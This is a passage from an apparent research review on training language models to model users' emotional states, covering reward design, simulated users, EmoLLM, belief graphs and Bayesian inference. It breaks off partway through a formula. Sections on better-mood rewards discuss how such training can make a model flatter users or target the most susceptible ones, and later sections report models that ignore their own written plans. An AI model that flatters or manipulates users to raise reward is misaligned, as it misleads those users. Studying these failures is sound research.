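*C* is a clinical score from 0 to 1, *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> are the worst errors in two groups, and *E* covers technical faults and excessive length. Recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient subtracts 3 points, enough to cancel a perfect clinical score. Diagnosis and management make up about half of *C*, so a model can't earn a high reward just by being sympathetic.

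Schmidgall and colleagues then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 cases. They acted out each case with both the trained and the original model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts.

| Psychiatrists' ratings | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (out of 5) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Empathy, as rated by the acting patient (out of 5) | 2.89 | 3.39 |
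| Good communication practices followed | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |

The trained model scored higher overall in 76.7% of cases. This is the best evidence so far that skills learned from simulated people carry over to conversations with real ones. Part of the improvement may come from persistence, since the trained model typically took 60 turns and the original only 8. Across cases, the increase in score was not clearly related to the increase in length, but a model that keeps asking questions will find out more even if it asks everyone the same ones.

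No human clinicians conducted interviews for comparison. On the clinical skills scale, 3 means "satisfactory" and 4 means "favourable", so the trained model was barely satisfactory on average. In separate simulated tests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it failed to treat an emergency as urgent in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5%. It failed most notably when the patient hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, as John might hide his panic behind a question about t-tests.

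### What simulated users get wrong

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic counselling conversations with real ones from a 1,300-conversation version of ESConv. Real help-seekers' messages were most often labelled neutral, gratitude or hope, while synthetic ones were most often labelled self-doubt, fear or anxiety. Some synthetic patients stayed distressed throughout, while others recovered more reliably than real people. In one synthetic dataset, 84.2% of conversations ended on a positive note, compared with 67.3% in ESConv.

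For training, it matters even more whether a simulated user's recovery depends on the replies. Gong and colleagues measured this with conditional mutual information:

*I*(*X*<sub>*t*</sub>; *Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the counsellor's strategy, and *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> and *Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> are the patient's distress before and after. The measure is zero if knowing the strategy doesn't help to predict the patient's next state. The researchers also corrected for the stage of the conversation, since patients may calm down towards the end whatever the counsellor does. The result was 0.039 bits for ESConv and 0.007 for conversations written by GPT-4o. Instructing GPT-4o to make the two speakers respond to each other raised the latter figure only to 0.013. Similar instructions had little effect on the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini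 3.1 Pro.

If a simulated John calms down by his eighth message whatever anyone tells him, good and bad replies will earn about the same reward, and training can't teach the model which ones helped. Gong and colleagues didn't test RLVER's simulator, which may do better because it has to reason about the effect of every reply. But they found weak responsiveness even when separate models played the patient and the counsellor.

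Training with a more difficult simulated user can produce a worse model. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a simulated user that revealed less about its feelings and accepted fewer of the model's approaches. When tested on equally reserved users, the model trained with this simulator scored 44.7, while the model trained with an easier one scored 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. This is a problem because models most need practice with people who hide their distress.

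The psychiatric study shows how much simulated results can differ from human ones. The standardised improvement was 2.11 with simulated patients and an automatic judge, but 0.71 with psychiatrists in both roles. The improvements on individual cases were also almost uncorrelated between the two settings (a correlation of 0.09). The simulation could identify the better model, but not how much better it was or with which patients.

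A model learns whatever its judge scores highly, including habits of style that the two may share if they come from the same company. When Schmidgall and colleagues replaced the Gemini judge with one from OpenAI, the improvement in simulated interviews shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues' improvement also shrank with a second judge, from 0.70 to 0.50 points. These comparisons are rough because judges can use the same scale differently, but in both studies the improvement was larger when scored by the judge used in training.

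### When a better mood is the wrong target

Training a model to raise users' emotion scores could teach it to flatter them, even if the scores were perfectly realistic. For example, many users might describe a quarrel in which they behaved badly. Telling them that they did nothing wrong might raise the mood of 70% of them by 20 points and annoy the other 30%, lowering their mood by 10, for an average gain of 11 points. A tactful but honest reply that raised everyone's mood by 5 points would score lower, so training would push the model towards telling everyone that they were right.

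*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies this problem in training with a mix of users whose goals the model can't see, which it describes as the usual situation in reinforcement learning for empathy. It notes that a model might endorse users more often either because it has become better at telling who is at fault or because it has lowered its standard for endorsing anyone. An average rating of users' moods can't distinguish the two. Letting the model see what kind of user it is talking to doesn't fully solve the problem, because training on user feedback can then teach it to target the most susceptible users.

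*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise attributes sycophancy to reward models that do not reliably distinguish real help from agreement. PERM's penalty for flattery and the clinical items in the psychiatric reward are attempts to prevent this. In John's case, a reward could require the reply to give the right statistical test as well as calm the student. Such a check is harder to find when someone asks whether to leave their partner.

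### Might scale and better rewards be enough?

There is a good case that further training on text could teach models to adapt their replies to users' mental states. Most of these experiments used small models, a few thousand training examples or fewer, and rewards with clear room for improvement. Anthropic's steering experiments with Claude suggest that larger networks already represent something about the user's emotions, so training may only need to connect those representations to the choice of reply. The psychiatric interviews show that a flawed simulator can still teach skills that work with people. No evidence so far shows that a text-trained network cannot adapt. Obvious next steps include more varied simulated users, several independent judges, and rewards that depend on each user's actual needs.

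Nearly all the reported gains are in average quality, which is the main weakness of the case. Training can raise the average by making every reply warmer or every interview longer, without adapting to the individual user. The comparison using swapped notes comes closest to measuring adaptation, and it showed only a small benefit from having the right information.

The two-message test from the previous section could show whether further training on text is enough. Researchers would first train models of several sizes with a reward that ranks different replies first for the two Johns. If adaptation rose with model size and better rewards, and held up when people hid their feelings, there would be little reason to change the architecture. If ratings kept rising while adaptation stayed near zero, that would be evidence against relying on further training. The evidence would be stronger still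 if a model of the same size, trained on the same conversations, adapted much better when given an explicit account of the user's state, such as the structured record that EmoLLM adds.

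## Does writing out the user's state before replying help?

A chat model can answer John without first writing down that he is panicking. Developers can instead make it fill in a record of the user's state, then write the reply with that record in its context. There is some reason to expect this to help, since in the mouldy crisps example GPT-4o predicted Mary's behaviour much better after researchers reminded it of its own answer about what she knew.

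Several recent systems write a record of the user's state before replying. In *Empathy-R1* (2025), the record covers the user's emotion and its context, its cause and the beliefs behind it, what the user wants from the conversation, and a strategy for the reply. *EchoChat* (2026) writes a similar record for speech. When a user says "Oh, fantastic!" in a disgusted voice, it writes that the user is being sarcastic and feels irritated and helpless, and that the reply should validate the feeling. *EmoLLM* (March 2026) has the most detailed record and enough comparisons to estimate how much writing the record helps.

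### From facts to a strategy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, call their record an Appraisal Reasoning Graph. It has five fields: the facts of the situation (*F*), the user's needs (*N*), their appraisals (*A*), their emotion (*E*) and a response strategy (*S*). Arrows show what each field should depend on:

(*F*, *N*) → *A* → *E*

(*F*, *N*, *A*, *E*) → *S*

An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event against their goals and their ability to cope. The graph needs this field because the same facts can lead to different emotions. Of two students who have been stuck for three hours, one may think he will never understand statistics and the other that he has nearly got it. For John, the graph might look like this:

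| Field | Panicking John | Confident John |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Three groups of scores; hours of work; doubts he belongs on the course | Three groups of scores; data tidied; two tests left to choose from |
| Needs | To know that he isn't stupid; a way to start | To settle the choice of test |
| Appraisals | It matters, it is going badly, and he can't cope with it | It matters, it is going well, and he can handle it |
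| Emotion | Panic, some shame | Eagerness |
| Strategy | Say that most people get stuck here, name the test, give one step | Name the test, explain why it beats several t-tests |

The graph also corresponds to a formula for the probability of a reply *y* to a conversation *x*, where the sum runs over all possible records:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*F* | *x*) p(*N* | *x*) p(*A* | *F*, *N*) p(*E* | *A*) p(*S* | *F*, *N*, *A*, *E*) p(*y* | *x*, *F*, *N*, *A*, *E*, *S*)

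The actual system doesn't follow the formula strictly. It writes one record as ordinary text, then the reply. In the formula, the emotion depends only on the appraisals, but John's whole message is still in the network's input when it writes "panic", so the network may take the emotion directly from his apologies. Even in the formula, the last factor includes *x*, so the reply can depend directly on the conversation and not on the record.

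### Training the model to keep a record

Zhang, Li and colleagues first continue pretraining Qwen3-8B on the ESConv conversations, with a short record before each context that draws on a database of emotional common sense. They then train the model to imitate full records and replies that GPT-5-mini writes for a tenth of the contexts in four other collections. On some turns GPT-5-mini writes only a reply, which teaches the model to skip the record when a message seems simple.

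The second stage is reinforcement learning, with GPT-5-mini simulating the user. After writing a candidate reply, the model switches to the user's role and predicts how that reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotion. In the paper's example, a user with a deadline tomorrow feels like shutting down, and the candidate reply recommends a checklist. The model predicts the user may feel even more pressured, because the reply assumes they can organise themselves.

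A judge, also GPT-5-mini, then scores each turn:

reward = *a* × factual reliability + *b* × quality of the record + *c* × quality of the prediction − *d* × overthinking

The whole conversation earns a further reward if the user's emotional state improves. The score for the prediction depends on whether it is plausible, fits the context and agrees with the chosen strategy, not directly on whether the user feels better. If the model correctly predicts that its reply will make John feel worse, the reply loses points only because that outcome doesn't fit a strategy of calming him down.

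The model can also predict several steps ahead. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that stopping after *n* steps misjudges the value of a reply by at most

γ<sup>*n*</sup> *R*<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and *R*<sub>max</sub> is 1, the bound falls only from 9 to 7.29 between one step and three, so the theorem is not much of an argument for looking further ahead. It also ignores errors in the predictions. In the experiments, three steps did work better than one, and further steps brought little more. EmoLLM makes these predictions only during training.

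The penalty for overthinking discourages the model from writing records for simple queries, and the trained model seems to write few. Its turns are only 20 to 23 tokens longer than the original model's, but the record in the deadline example has about 70 words. Unless the replies became much shorter, most turns can't contain a full record. That could be a problem for John, whose question about t-tests looks simple if you overlook his state.

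### How much of the gain comes from the record?

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the system in simulated conversations, starting from 100 scenarios from each of four collections. These are the results for EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations:

| | Success (%) | Final emotional state (1–5) | EA (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7 | 4.58 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to fill in the graph | 91.0 | 4.67 | 4.10 |
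| PERM | 91.8 | 4.79 | 4.28 |
| EmoLLM without the graph | 86.4 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| EmoLLM without rewards for predictions | 87.2 | 4.61 | 4.67 |
| EmoLLM without the first stage | 90.2 | 4.73 | 4.79 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1 | 4.86 | 4.92 |

A conversation succeeds if a language model judges that the user has reached a satisfactory emotional resolution. The final emotional state is a language model's rating of how distressed or relieved the simulated user sounds. For EA (empathic appropriateness), the judge considers the reply's warmth, validation, lack of judgment and fit to the user's needs. A model that is equally warm to everyone could do well on the first three.

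EmoLLM's success rate is 3.4 points higher than the original model's, but just prompting the original model to fill in the graph gains 2.3 of those points. The remaining 1.1 points are about one conversation in a hundred. Even that difference is a little puzzling, because it depends on a reported success rate of 92.1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues report averages over three runs, and three runs of 100 conversations could average 92.0% or 92.3% but not 92.1%. EmoLLM leads PERM, the method from the previous section that rewards a correct analysis of the user, by only 0.3 points.

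The prompt accounts for 0.26 of a 1.08-point improvement in EA, and removing the graph from the trained system lowers EA by 0.35. So the graph seems to add about 0.3 points, and the rest of the training 0.7 or 0.8. A large effect of training on this score is unsurprising, because the model was tested with the same simulated user it trained with.

Success depends more on the graph after the model is trained. Without the graph, the trained model succeeds less often than the original one, and 5.7 points less often than the full system. This is the study's best evidence that the graph helps, but the researchers trained each version only once, so luck in training could explain part of the difference.

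The effects were smaller in technical support, the collection closest to John's question. EA rose from 3.41 to 3.58 with the prompt and to 3.71 with the full system, and the user's final emotional state hardly changed (4.13 to 4.17). Learning to write records lowered factual accuracy in medical conversations from 87.5% to 76.1% after the first stage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards accuracy, then raised it to 91.9%.

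In a small blinded check, people ranked whole conversations by EmoLLM, the original model and a conventionally fine-tuned model. EmoLLM ranked best on average in all four collections. The check didn't include the original model prompted to fill in the graph, so the rankings can't show what training adds beyond the prompt. None of the tests compared replies to the same request from users in different states.

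### A record can make things worse

A written record of the user's state helps only if it is reasonably accurate. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people to describe a recent emotional event and explain how they had evaluated it, including whether it mattered to them and how much control they had. The same people then rated the event on 22 appraisals and said what they had felt, so the study didn't rely on third-party labels.

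Six models predicted these ratings and emotions from the story alone, and then with an explanation added. When the explanation came from the person who lived through the event, all six predicted the appraisals better. When the models wrote their own explanations, four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, predicted the appraisals worse. GPT-5.2's score for naming negative emotions also fell by about 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion.

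Exaggeration like this could make a written record harmful. If a model writes that a tired user is devastated and plans its reply accordingly, it would have replied better without the record. EmoLLM's training may reduce the problem, but its judge, like PERM's, can check only whether the record is coherent and fits the conversation, not whether it matches what the user felt.

### Keeping the record for later turns

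During EmoLLM's training, the records don't stay in the conversation history, so on later turns the model can see John's first message but not what it concluded from it.

A system from November 2026 keeps those conclusions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoTrace*, train a 3-billion-weight model to write three labels before each reply: the user's emotional state, a support strategy and the emotion that the supporter should express. The labels and the reply all go into the history, so on the next turn the model predicts

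p(labels, reply | new message, earlier messages, earlier labels, earlier replies)

The main tests use MESC, a collection of therapy scenes from television series. In the simplest comparison, a model trained to write labels before its reply scored 17.4 out of 100 for overlap with the scripted reply, compared with 14.8 for a model trained to write only replies. Overlap is an imperfect measure of quality because the therapist's scripted line is only one of many suitable replies.

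Keeping earlier labels in the history made less difference. Removing them lowered the score for identifying the user's emotion from 85.1 to 84.3, the score for choosing the strategy from 64.2 to 62.8, and overlap with the script from 19.2 to 19.0. The effect looked larger over eight simulated turns, where a judge's total score fell from 2.64 to 2.21.

That last result may not reflect the replies. EmoTrace's final training stage changes only how the model words its replies, and omitting it made them less like the script, but the eight-turn score stayed at exactly 2.64. A score that depended on the replies should have changed at least slightly, so this one may depend mostly on the labels. Human raters did prefer EmoTrace's eight-turn conversations to those of other methods, but keeping the labels wasn't the only difference between EmoTrace and those methods.

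Writing down the user's state can also preserve a mistake. If the model labels a user's panic as sadness, the wrong label stays in its context for the rest of the conversation. EmoTrace chose the wrong strategy on about 36% of turns overall, but on 54% of the turns that followed a wrong choice. A version without EmoTrace's additional training did worse, at 68%. Some of this clustering of errors is natural, since difficult conversations tend to stay difficult.

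A system should keep some information about John longer than the rest. His panic may be over in ten minutes, but he will still be studying statistics next week. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) therefore separates a user state, which the system updates on every turn, from a memory that stores facts about the user.

*EmoTrace* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) uses the course of a person's emotions to write training data. One language model plays the person seeking help and another plays the counsellor, while a third component steers the seeker through three emotional stages, from initial impact through turbulence to integration. This produced 1,114 conversations in which the seeker's mood varies more than in four earlier collections. EmoTrace records the emotions of an invented person to make the conversation realistic, whereas the November system keeps a record of the person it is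 talking to.

### A state that nobody can read

The record can also be a list of numbers instead of words. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni et al., 2022) introduced HaRT, a language model that keeps such a list for each writer and learns to update it as it reads more of their messages.

*Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (2024) explains the mechanism. HaRT reads a person's messages in blocks. After each block, it combines the old user vector with activations from layer 11 of its 12 layers to make a new vector **u**. When it reads the next block, layer 2 uses this vector to compute the queries that determine which earlier words get attention:

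**q** = **W**[**h**; **u**]

Here **h** is the activation for the current word, the brackets join the two lists end to end, and **W** is a matrix of learned weights. The model can therefore attend to different words in the same sentence depending on who wrote it. Training rewards only better prediction of the next word, so no one has to decide in advance which emotions or needs the vector should represent.

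However, nobody can tell by looking at the vector whether it represents "panicking", and it may not represent anything so short-lived. A block can contain up to 1,024 tokens, enough for many messages written in different moods. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) trained a version that updates the vector after every document. For outcomes averaged over documents or people, the best predictors were word and document representations computed using the vector. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) uses HaRT to predict well-being, on the grounds that psychological traits are stable. A vector that mostly captured traits would be nearly the same for both Johns. These studies also test predictions about the writer, not replies to the writer.

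### Does the reply follow the record?

EmoLLM and the November EmoTrace are structured but not symbolic. Their records have named fields in a fixed order, which a person can read. But the same network writes the record and the reply, and after training, nothing outside the network checks that the emotion follows from the appraisals or that the reply carries out the strategy. A model could write "reassure first" as its strategy and then start explaining the assumptions of analysis of variance without reassuring the user.

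Models do depart from their own plans. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, trained a model on recordings of 154 qualified counsellors to write down the client's state and a plan before replying. In about 40% of cases, the plan didn't fit the state or the reply didn't carry out the plan. Rewarding good replies barely helped, so the researchers added a reward for consistency:

consistency = min(fit of plan to state, fit of reply to plan)

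reward = quality of reply × [α + (1 − α) × consistency]

Taking the minimum prevents a good plan from making up for a reply that ignores it. If α is 0.5 and the reply carries out the plan only weakly, scoring 0.3, the model loses 35% of its reward. With this change, the share of inconsistent cases fell from 43% to 12%.

Consistency doesn't prove that the record caused the reply. John's panicked message could lead a model to write "reassure him" and also, independently, to reassure him. Zheng, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and Zhang, Li and colleagues caution that EmoLLM's records may not faithfully explain how it reached its replies. The same problem affects a check in *AURAL* (2026), where a judge found that 91.3% of replies fully carried out the written plan, compared with 6.0% when the plan came from a different conversation. A reply about exam nerves will rarely carry out a plan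 for a bereaved widow, whether or not the reply's own plan influenced it. It would be more informative to check how often replies to the *same* message carry out the plan when the model that wrote them had written no plan.

To test whether the record affects the reply, researchers have to edit the record and keep the conversation the same. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models on four tasks unrelated to emotion. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false and then giving a total. The researchers flip some of the marks and ask for the total again. Since the marks determine the total, only one total is correct after each edit.

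Each model's answers were checked against its own records, then again after the records were edited. On three of the four tasks, the share of answers that agreed both times was around 20 percentage points lower than the share that agreed with the original record. The records had some influence on the answers, but the models often kept their original answer when the edited record no longer supported it.

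Models relied least on the record when they could get the answer without it. In a programming task, the model traces the steps of a short program and then gives its output. The largest Qwen model's answer agreed with its own trace 74% of the time, but agreed both before and after the trace was edited only 16% of the time. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 26% and 13%. A capable model can apparently work out the output from the program itself, so the trace makes little difference to its answer. Similarly, a capable model can recognise John's panic from his message, whatever is written in the record.

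Telling models to treat the record as the most reliable source had mixed results. For Qwen3-8B, it raised agreement before and after the edit from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited record brought agreement to 73% in chemistry but 29% in fact-checking, still below the original 31%. Having the model pass its record to a program that computed the answer worked best, usually reducing the gap to less than three points. There is no such program for John, because "reassure first" doesn't determine a reply the way a list of marks determines a total.

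*CAREBench* includes a similar test with emotions. Sun and colleagues chose cases where the person and an outside observer had evaluated an event in opposite ways, and replaced the person's explanation with the observer's. The predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B generally moved in the right direction, while those of EmoLLaMA, a model fine-tuned on emotional texts, hardly moved. So some models use a written appraisal when they predict an emotion, at least when they didn't write it themselves.

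None of these experiments tests how editing a record of the user's state changes the reply to that user. *PresenceBench* came closest by giving models the wrong percentages for a user's state, and its raters showed no clear preference for replies based on the right ones. With EmoLLM, researchers could pair each of John's two messages with each of the two records in the table above and have judges rate how reassuring the four replies are. If the replies to the panicked message are equally reassuring with both records, the record has no effect on reassurance. They should also try an equally long note about John's data, since writing anything first gives the network more computation before it replies.

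A model that follows the record isn't necessarily better for John. If the record wrongly lists him as confident, he is better off with a model that bases its reply on his apologies instead. But a developer who reads the record to learn why John got a particular reply, or edits it to correct a mistake, needs a model that follows it.

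## What would a symbolic or probabilistic model of the user add?

Systems like EmoLLM write down the user's state before they reply, but the same network writes both, and it can ignore the state it wrote down when it replies. In a neurosymbolic system, the language model reads John's message and fills in a few variables, such as whether he apologised and how long he says he has been working. A separate program made of rules or probabilities infers his state from these variables and chooses a strategy. The language model then writes a reply that carries out the strategy.

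A developer can read the user model's variables, change one and see how the choice of strategy changes, which is much harder to do with a network's activations. But the language model still interprets John's message and writes the reply, so it can misread the message or carry out a well-chosen strategy clumsily.

### From appraisals to emotions

Programs that reason about emotions are much older than chat models. *Emotionally Aligned?*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, describes several based on appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people appraise their situations. EmoLLM's records contain similar appraisals. One of the first of these programs, Elliott's Affective Reasoner (1992), used rules from the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins.

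OCC distinguishes 22 types of emotion by what a person is evaluating. People judge events against their goals, actions against their standards and objects against their tastes. If John thinks he may fail his course, he is judging an undesirable event that hasn't happened yet, which OCC classifies as fear. If he also blames himself for starting late, he is judging his own action against his standards, which OCC classifies as shame.

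EMA (short for Emotion and Adaptation), which Marsella and Gratch published in 2009, recalculates a person's emotions as the situation changes. These are some of its rules in simplified form:

| Emotion | Is the event desirable? | How likely is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Yes | Uncertain |
| Joy | Yes | Certain |
| Fear | No | Uncertain |
| Sadness | No | Certain |

An undesirable event also causes anger if somebody else is to blame for it. The strength of an emotion depends on both variables:

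intensity = |desirability| × likelihood

Suppose failing has a desirability of −0.8 for John and he thinks it 70% likely. His fear is then 0.56. A reply that names the right test and gives him one thing to do might lower the likelihood to 20% and his fear to 0.16. Telling him instead that one bad mark won't decide his degree might raise the desirability to −0.4, which lowers his fear to 0.28. So the rules also predict how different replies would change his fear, which a label like "panicked" can't. In this simple version, though, telling John that his panic is understandable changes neither number. People often find such reassurance comforting, so the rules must leave out something important.

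Hota and colleagues tested how well language models predict emotions without such rules, using 11 short stories and the ratings that 106 people had given in an earlier study. Seven stories were aimed at basic emotions such as joy, fear and shame, and four at anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which the researchers call aversive. Each model answered ten times per story, either rating the intensity of every emotion from 0 to 1 or choosing a single emotion. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers explain.

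| Model | Basic, intensity | Basic, choice | Aversive, intensity | Aversive, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Hota and colleagues conclude that models miss subtle emotions because they have no explicit theory of how emotions arise. The intensity ratings are weak evidence for this. In a regression, dividing the typical error by √(1 − *R*²) gives the spread of people's ratings. GPT-4o's reported error of 0.02 implies that people's average ratings of the aversive emotions varied by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other models' errors imply much the same. The spread for the basic emotions was about 0.14. People rated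 the four aversive emotions almost equally strong in every story, which left very little variation for a model to explain.

The choices are better evidence of a weakness, because people's choices did differ between stories and GPT-4o's choices explained none of that variation. But there were only four such stories, and the choices of Phi-4, a small open model, explained over half of it.

Hota and colleagues propose adding an appraisal model to the language model as a remedy, but they leave building this system to future work. They also didn't run an appraisal model on the same stories for comparison, although two of them had helped develop one and had tested it on those stories in 2024. So they report a problem with language models but don't show that appraisal rules would fix it.

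### Tracking what each person believes

Beliefs are easier to put into symbols than feelings. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, built a system called SymbolicToM that draws a separate graph of the world for every character in a story. In one story, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob then moves the celery to a box. SymbolicToM reads the story one sentence at a time:

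1. A language model states what each action leads to ("The celery is in the box"), and another program turns this into a link between "celery" and "box".
2. The system adds the link to a graph of the real world and deletes any link that it contradicts.
3. It works out who witnessed the change, which in these stories means everyone in the same room.
4. It updates the graphs of the witnesses only. Bob's graph now has the celery in the box, while Alice's still has it in the basket.

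Other graphs represent what Bob thinks Alice believes, and so on. To answer where Alice will look for the celery, the system gives a language model the sentences behind her graph and asks only where the celery is, so the model no longer has to reason about Alice's mind.

With this help, GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, a benchmark of such stories, rose by 38 percentage points to 92%. When Sclar and colleagues changed the stories' structure, the same help raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58% to 100% on stories with two rooms and from 62% to 100% on stories with three active characters. A GPT-3 model they had trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original stories but only 51% and 68% on the two changed sets.

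For John, a belief graph could record that he thinks everyone else finds statistics easy and that he doesn't know about analysis of variance. A reply could then correct that belief and explain analysis of variance without going over what he already knows. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the same idea could work for emotions, but they tested it only on beliefs about where things are.

Later results are less impressive. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods. SymbolicToM scored 98.6% on ToMi but 44.5% on Hi-ToM, which tests deeper levels of nested belief. GPT-4o, the model it used, scored 50.0% on Hi-ToM by itself. Saxena and colleagues tried a prompt-based version on three small models. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.4% to 47.5% on Hi-ToM and from 42.5% to 48.8% on OpenToM, but the other two models did better with other prompts. Graphs seem to help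 most when the stories follow the rules the graphs assume.

### One message, one update

A belief graph records that Alice either believes something or doesn't. A system that reads John's message will rarely be so sure of his state, and Bayes' rule gives it a way to keep track of how sure it is:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

Suppose that a quarter of the students who ask a tutoring service about tests are panicking and the rest are confident. Suppose that 60% of the panicking students apologise for asking, and 10% of the confident ones do. These numbers are invented. John's message contains an apology.

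| | Panicking | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: how common the state is | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood: how often such students apologise | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Posterior: the same, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The apology raises the probability that John is panicking from 25% to 67%. To choose a strategy, the program needs to know how well each one suits each state. It weights these values, here out of 5, by the posterior probabilities:

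| Strategy | If panicking | If confident | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure at length, then answer | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.83 |
| Answer at once | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.50 |
| Answer at once, with one line of reassurance | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.93 |

The program chooses the compromise, although another reply would be better if it knew John's state for certain. A system that stored the label "panicked" without recording any uncertainty would reassure him at length. The best argument for using probabilities instead of labels is that they let the program choose a reply that works either way, as a good teacher does when unsure how a student feels.

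The result is only as reliable as the invented numbers, however. If John apologises for everything, an apology might be 60% likely when he is panicking and 50% likely when he isn't. The posterior is then 29%, and the program should just answer. The program can also overestimate the probability that he is panicking by counting the same evidence twice. If John apologises again in his next message, the second apology may only reflect the same habit as the first. But if the program treats it as new evidence with the original likelihoods, the probability that he is panicking rises to 92%.

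### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

Recent systems use a language model to estimate the likelihood of what people write, because nobody has a table of likelihoods for everything they might write. A separate algorithm combines the estimates.

AutoToM, built by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, assumes that people act sensibly given their beliefs and goals, and infers those beliefs and goals from their actions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy, and she makes the cappuccino. The question is whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. AutoToM first models only the state of the pitcher and her belief, which gives each answer a probability of 50%. It then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wanted to serve oat milk would be unlikely to pour milk she believed was almond,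 so the probability that Noor believes it is oat milk rises to 90%.

AutoToM decides for itself which variables to include, by scoring each possible model of the person:

utility = −*H* − α × (number of mental variables)

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0.69 for an even split between two answers and 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10. The second term, where α is a small positive number, discourages needless complexity. The score rewards certainty whether or not it is justified, so a set of variables that led to a confident mistake would also score well.

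These are the results on three of five benchmarks, with the average for all five (percentages correct). Apart from Gemini, every method used GPT-4o.

| Method | ToMi | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| LIMP, a hand-built Bayesian method | 44.6 | 55.3 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 54.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

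AutoToM leads the best reasoning model by about 8 points, but most of that lead comes from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching a house for an object. Without it, the lead would be about 3 points.

AutoToM's uncertainty also resembles people's. In a classic experiment, people watched a character walk around a grid of food trucks and judged what the character wanted and believed. AutoToM's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. A model whose stated confidence is unrelated to people's judgments would be a poor guide to when a compromise reply is best.

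*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser method called thought tracing. A language model writes four hypotheses, in ordinary sentences, about what a person is thinking. Each time the person acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The algorithm turns the ratings into weights, drops implausible hypotheses and has the language model extend the others. Sentences can describe states that a fixed list would leave out, such as "He thinks asking for help proves he doesn't belong here."

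On a reworded version of ToMi, thought tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, higher than that of any reasoning model tested. Its accuracy rose from 38.5% to 84.5% on characters with false beliefs but fell from 80.5% to 67.5% on characters with true beliefs. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4o becoming more inclined to judge that someone is mistaken. A system that became more inclined to infer panic would similarly do better when John is panicking and worse when he is confident. On MMToM-QA, o1 scored 76.5%, while GPT-4o with thought tracing scored at most 69.0%.

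### Teaching the network to do the inference

AutoToM and thought tracing both need many calls to a language model for every inference, which makes them slow. In June 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to produce weighted hypotheses directly. The model watches what someone does, writes several hypotheses *m*<sub>*i*</sub> about their goal and gives each a probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. Its reward is

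Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> [log P(actions | *m*<sub>*i*</sub>) + log P(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>)] − Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub>

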